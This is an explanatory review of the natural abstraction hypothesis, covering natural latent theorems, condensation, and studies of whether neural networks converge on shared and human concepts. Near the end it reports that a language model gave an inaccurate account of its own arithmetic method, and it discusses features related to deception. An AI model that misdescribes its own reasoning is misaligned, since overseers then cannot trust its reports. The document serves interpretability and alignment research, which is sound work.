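Strict redundancy is a demanding condition for a concept to meet. Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs up and a bather gets goose pimples below the same temperature. Someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature by looking at the bather, but still doesn't know the exact temperature. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent like this temperature "stochastic", and one whose value can be read off exactly or almost exactly "deterministic". *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024) gives a weaker guarantee for stochastic latents, which is that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's latent and some independent noise.

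In many cases, discarding the noise leaves a deterministic latent that is almost as good. In the bathroom example, that latent is whether the temperature is below the fogging point. For a coin, *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) replaces the exact bias with its first binary digit, which shows whether the bias is above or below one half. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that this always works, and in April 2025 they offered a prize for a proof.

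In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* and said they expected nearly all their later work to build on it. In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that a supporting result was false (Lorell 2025, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*). Its proof had dropped a term that was wrongly assumed to shrink to zero. Gillen and Harwood then built examples that broke the claimed bound by arbitrarily large factors. Wentworth and Lorell were soon more than 80% confident that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

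They were too pessimistic. Gillen and Harwood had refuted a step in the proof, but when they searched numerically for counterexamples to the theorem itself, they found none. The best deterministic latent always had an error within about twice that of the stochastic one. Lorell soon proved a substitute for the broken step using a different measure of error, and in August 2026 he published a proof of the full theorem. He had spent about a month getting language models to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For any two observables with finitely many possible values, and any stochastic latent L, there is a deterministic latent D such that:

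I(X; Y | D) + H(D | X) + H(D | Y) ≤ C · [I(X; Y | L) + I(L; Y | X) + I(L; X | Y)]

Here I(X; Y | D) is the number of bits that X reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, and C is the same constant in every case.

Lorell's proof gave C = 1771. Other contributors, also working with language models, reduced it to 698 and then to 96, and one showed that it can't be below 1.948. If a stochastic latent has a total error of a thousandth of a bit, a constant of 1771 allows the deterministic one an error of almost 1.8 bits. That guarantee is useless for a yes-or-no concept, which contains at most one bit. A constant of 96 limits the error to less than a tenth of a bit. The contributor who found the lower limit on C also proved a version for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number.

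The theorem extends the translation guarantee to more cases. Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, because a researcher can search for three variables where each mediates between the other two. A researcher who finds such a triple now knows that a more definite concept must underlie it. But the proof doesn't show how to construct that concept, and Lorell says the proof is barely readable. One contributor also doubted that the result matters much compared with other open questions in the programme.

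### Many concepts at once

A natural latent is a single summary, but human concepts form a large system in which some depend on others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, extends agreement to whole systems of latent variables. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* with the example of an information desk. Visitors ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, putting the equations in a shared notebook saves the clerk from fetching them twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects.

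A condensation organizes information about data into latent variables, each tagged with the observables it helps to explain. It is perfect if answering a question about the observables never requires retrieving more information than the answer needs. Eisenstat proved that two nearly perfect condensations of the same data must approximately correspond. Each concept in one can be approximately determined from the matching concept in the other, together with the more general concepts above it. A natural latent is the special case with one shared latent variable.

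Some data have no near-perfect condensation. Demski adds that the theory ignores how much calculation the clerk must do, and that its rule for fetching notebooks is hard to justify except by the results it gives. He suggests that a trade-off between the resources needed to store information and those needed to fetch it might be more realistic.

In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat also expects the latents in two systems to match one-to-one only if they are well separated, meaning roughly that no two of them help to explain almost the same observations. Otherwise, a few latents in one system together determine each latent in the other. His example is a random walk, a path that goes up or down randomly at each step. If two people summarise the path by noting its height at different points, each can estimate the other's figures from a few of their own, but no single figure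 of one person's matches a single figure of the other's. He suspects that the same problem arises in visual scenes, since a tree's overall shape and the position of a large branch are not cleanly separate facts.

This is relevant to Wentworth's claim that natural concepts are discrete, with no near-duplicates. Retargeting an AI's search would be much harder if the target corresponded to a loose group of the AI's variables rather than a single variable. Eisenstat's clearest example of a good match involves sums of dice rolls, and he says the theory needs less artificial examples. Until it has them, we can't tell whether human concepts correspond to single variables or loose groups.

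### What the theorems leave out

The most serious of the 2023 criticisms was that information theory doesn't account for how a mind stores its information. Chan, Lang and Jenner gave the example of a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A scrambled newspaper contains as much information as the original, and any score printed in the original is still a function of the scrambled text, but nobody can read it. By the standard of the translation theorem, a mind that stored its information about the world this way would share our concepts, even though it might as well be alien for the purposes of alignment.

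Wentworth fully agreed with this point and said it had become his main work. He also admitted that he had been overexcited in calling parts of the hypothesis basically proven. He defended the lack of major experiments, saying he wanted to find the right ideas quickly and ran small tests when they would help. Another reader wanted more attention to learning theory, since two minds can't share a concept if one of them would need an impossible amount of data or computing power to learn it.

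At the end of 2025, *The Plan* still listed representation as an open problem. The mathematics can identify the information that parts of the world share, but not the natural way to represent it. Wentworth wonders, for instance, why almost every technical diagram consists of parts joined by lines, and whether that format would suit any high-level description. The mathematics also leaves out high-level laws. It might identify temperature, pressure and volume as the right variables for a gas without giving the equation that relates them. And it provides no efficient way to generate a realistic sample of the details from a summary.

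Even less is known about how the structure of the world ends up inside a trained network. Wentworth thinks explaining this will probably require something like singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible settings. One commenter objected that the theory's basic version describes an idealised learner that considers every setting, whereas real training moves through them in small steps and may never reach some solutions. Wentworth has also warned that anyone who tries to apply the theorems directly to language models is probably very confused.

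## Whether neural networks converge on the same concepts, and on ours

Experiments on neural networks support the natural abstraction hypothesis only if they show that networks learn the same concepts as one another and as people, and that the structure of the world is the cause. The cause matters because almost every large network learns from text and photographs that people made, so networks could resemble each other and us just by copying our concepts. Researchers have plenty of data on agreement between networks, less on agreement with people, and very little on the cause.

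### How to compare two networks

Most of this research starts from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes that as networks become more capable, they converge toward one shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design and whether they learn from images or text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and networks learn from them to model the reality that produced them.

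A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation. Researchers can't compare two networks' lists directly, because the numbers mean different things and the lists may differ in length. They instead measure representational similarity, which is how closely two networks match in which inputs they represent as alike. Suppose a vision model processes 1,024 photographs and a language model processes their captions. For a photograph of a heron, the researchers list the ten photographs that the vision model places closest to it, and the ten captions that the language model places closest to the heron's caption. If two of the listed photographs have their captions on the other list, the heron scores 0.2. The score for the two models is the average over all the inputs. Identical representations score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.01.

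Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those able to solve more tasks had more similar representations, while weak models differed from each other in many ways. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, scoring each pair by the average fraction of an input's ten nearest neighbours that the two models shared. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations agreed with those of the vision models. The highest score was about sixteen times the chance level, but it was still only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left it open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

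"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have fewer options. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And deep networks favour simple solutions, which stops a large model from using its extra capacity on a complicated solution of its own.

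They also prove convergence in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time or came from random moments. The best it can do is to make the similarity between them equal, up to a constant, to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If gulls and waves occur together ten times more often than chance would predict, their similarity is log 10. Now suppose that each event in the world produces exactly one image and exactly one caption. Gull captions then occur with wave captions exactly as often as gull pictures occur with wave pictures, so a network that learns from captions and one that learns from pictures end up with the same similarities.

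Real images and captions don't match up like this. A picture can have many captions, and Huh and colleagues concede that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". This is a serious limitation for alignment, where most of the concepts that matter are abstract, like freedom of speech, rather than visible, like gulls.

### Do the scores measure convergence?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. Width raises scores because even random numbers look somewhat similar on some measures when representations have many dimensions and the test has few inputs. Depth raises scores because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer one gives 768 chances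 to find a high score by luck.

Their correction is to shuffle the captions so they no longer match their images, repeat the whole search many times, and count only the part of the real score that exceeds what shuffling produces. They applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models, on the same kind of Wikipedia data. One popular measure, linear CKA, compares the two models' complete tables of similarities between inputs. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement. They named this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student, and say it "refines rather than refutes" the original.

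Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction itself can remove a real trend. The score that linear CKA gives to shuffled data is higher for some layers than for others. When researchers take the best match over all layers, the layers with the highest chance scores largely set the threshold, even if the real match is somewhere else. If those chance scores grow quickly with model size, the correction penalises large models too heavily. The effect varied a lot between four families of language models:

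| Model family | Correlation of CKA with model size, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right, though their results also give reasons to distrust the trends in general. Two of the families contain only three model sizes. And when they prepared the BLOOMZ data slightly differently, the trends at the middle layer reversed for both the nearest-neighbour score and CKA.

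You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the contrast between local and global agreement is misleading, because the local measure uses only the identity of the neighbours while the global ones use distances. They built a global measure that doesn't compare distances. For each model, they connected all the inputs into a single network with the shortest possible total length of links, then counted the links that two models shared. Agreement was above chance in all 204 pairs of models and generally rose with model size. It weakened quickly when they also required shared links to have similar lengths. When a link whose lengths differed by 10% received only about a third of its credit, the scores fell to 35–39% of their original level. When a 1% difference reduced the credit by the same amount, the scores fell to less than 6%.

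So models agree much more on which inputs are linked than on how far apart they are. It is less clear whether this counts as global agreement, since Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour.

### Coarse and fine agreement

Two models can agree on a collection of 1,024 images because there are few alternatives. If it contains only a few vehicles, both models will match a car with the other vehicles. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million. A vision model might then match the car with another car photographed from the same angle, while a language model might match its caption with one about the same make of car. The vision-language score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on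 the larger collections, so enlarging the collection does not bring every pair's score close to zero.

The agreement between vision and language models held steady when Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow with the collection, so that it always contained 1% of the inputs. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000 neighbours, and agreement at that scale shows little more than that both models have a category like "vehicle". Shi and colleagues object that ten neighbours in a larger collection is a stricter test, so some of the fall is to be expected. They are right, but the stronger claim still fails, because the two models agree on broad categories and disagree on the arrangement within them. Longer captions narrowed the gap only up to about 100–250 words, so missing detail can't be the whole explanation.

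Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend has continued. It predicted that language models that beat the strongest one in the 2024 comparison on tests of reasoning and knowledge would agree more closely with the vision model, but they did not. On two older tests of language ability, the trend partly continued. This plateau undermines the hope that more capability will bring full agreement. But agreement didn't decline, so the result doesn't confirm the prediction that capable AIs will move away from each other's concepts, or from ours.

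Nearly all of these tests use models that process images or text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) considers models that predict the results of actions, and describes this extension as largely unexplored. This gap is important because concepts about actions are among those where Yudkowsky expects less overlap.

### What a similarity score leaves out

Even a perfect score would not show what the shared representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an old problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a network sees a dog or a horse in bad light. The state could mean "dog", with the horse as a mistake, or it could mean "dog or dimly lit horse". Correlations can't distinguish these meanings, and two networks that both responded this way would still get a perfect score. Landau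 and Keren suggest studying how the rest of the network uses the state. The distinction matters for any plan to retarget an AI's search.

Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues' work and the success of merging separate networks as part of the "ample empirical evidence" that minds converge on concepts. The evidence fits their theory only loosely. Their theorem gives the conditions under which one mind's latent variable is a function of another's, while similarity scores measure whether two models place the same inputs near each other. In the car example, both models could represent the make and the angle but weight them differently. Every concept would then have an exact translation, even though the neighbours differed. Similarity scores, whether high or low, are therefore weaker evidence about the natural abstraction hypothesis than they seem.

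Better evidence for translation comes from stitching, in which researchers connect part of one network to part of another. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment by Merullo and colleagues that joined a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, a very simple kind of translation. The combined system captioned images and answered questions about them well. The translation was therefore short for ordinary visual concepts, unlike the one in Wentworth's pessimistic scenario, where translating between ontologies takes a translation too long to use.

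### Comparing networks with people

One way to test agreement with humans is to compare networks with brains. In a typical study, volunteers listen to a story in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through blood flow, and a language model processes the same story. Researchers then fit a linear formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's internal activity. The model's "brain score" measures how accurate these predictions are.

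López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 such studies. Several found that larger models predict brain activity better, and in one the gain grew roughly with the logarithm of model size. The reviewers take this as support for the Platonic hypothesis, which is too generous. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, and controlled for the number of dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Gröger and colleagues found a similar problem with width, since a longer list of numbers gives the formula more values to fit the data with. In another of the studies, models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions, and further gains in predicting text didn't improve the match.

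The match between language models and brain activity is probably real. Merlin and Toneva found that some of it remained in the brain's language regions after they accounted for the individual words and for the model's skill at predicting the next one. But the match shows only that a formula can extract some of the same information from both systems. fMRI is far too coarse to tell whether a brain and a network share a concept like loyalty.

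Interpretability researchers look for individual concepts inside a model, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the model's activity into a large set of "features", of which only a few are active at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's researchers used one to find millions of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature became active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge, in English or other languages, and when it was shown a photograph of the bridge. When the researchers amplified this feature, the model claimed to be the bridge. They also found features related to deception and flattery, which are more relevant to alignment.

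These results count against the strongest reading of Lethality 33. Amplifying a feature also shows that the model uses it, which partly answers Landau and Keren. But people choose the labels, usually by looking at the examples that activate a feature most strongly, and they publish the features they recognise. A feature labelled "deception" might respond to stories about liars but not to the unfamiliar kinds of deception that an overseer would most need to detect.

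### The problem of shared data

Neural networks may have human concepts because people supplied them. A language model learns from sentences that already divide the world into dogs, promises and marriages. Photographs also reflect human interests, since people point cameras at things they care about. Koepke and colleagues say that overlap in networks' internet data is enough reason to expect them to agree on broad categories. Huh and colleagues say that AI researchers often try to build systems that think like people, which could make networks converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

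Their study of colour shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. They estimated how similar colours are in two ways, from how often the colours appear together in images and from language models. Both methods gave roughly the arrangement that people perceive, with similar colours close together. The match may come from the structure of the world, but it may also come from human perception, because people wrote the text and engineers design cameras to record light much as human eyes see it. An AI that sensed infrared might arrange colours differently.

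The origin of a human concept in an AI hardly matters to an engineer who wants to find it inside today's models, but it affects whether more capable AIs will keep it. If AIs share our concepts because the structure of the world makes them useful, they should keep them as they become more capable. If they copied them from us, they may replace them once they learn mainly from their own experience. An AI that knows more than any human also can't copy from us the concepts it needs for what only it knows.

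### Concepts learned without people

The best evidence on this comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues found that they could predict many familiar chess concepts, such as the balance of pieces and the safety of the king, from the network's internal activity, and that these predictions became more accurate as training went on. AlphaZero could not have copied these concepts from human players, so the structure of the game must have favoured them.

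AlphaZero also had concepts that people lacked. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that explained why it chose one line of play over another. They kept a pattern only if it was missing from human games and they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero using example positions. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles.

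This suggests that a concept can be new to the best human players and still learnable. But the study was small, and some of the improvement could have come from practice. The selection also favoured concepts that are easy to teach, so we don't know how many of AlphaZero's other concepts a grandmaster couldn't learn. The players didn't have to state what they had learned, and solving similar puzzles doesn't prove that they had acquired the same concept as the network.

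Convergence is also especially likely in chess, because the rules are complete and AlphaZero and a grandmaster have the same goal and see the same board. Wentworth's argument predicts agreement under these conditions. Yudkowsky has no reason to dispute this, since he expects an AI to share our concept of electrons, and chess has no counterpart to "what the user intends".

### Familiar answers from unfamiliar methods

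A network can share a concept with people and work with it in a way that no person would. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. People usually add the 6 and the 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. The model instead used two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, the other determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5, and together they gave 95.

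Yudkowsky's remark that nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking was fair, and this is a small example of the strangeness he expected. But the researchers could explain the model's method in a few sentences, as an unfamiliar arrangement of ordinary concepts such as "about 90" and "ends in 5". It is hard to judge how often a model's methods are built from familiar concepts, because the researchers said their technique gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

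When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from human text, but had separately learned its own way of adding. A model's account of what it means by "honest" or "what the user intends" could be wrong for the same reason, so anyone who wants to use such a concept as a target will have to look inside the network to check it.
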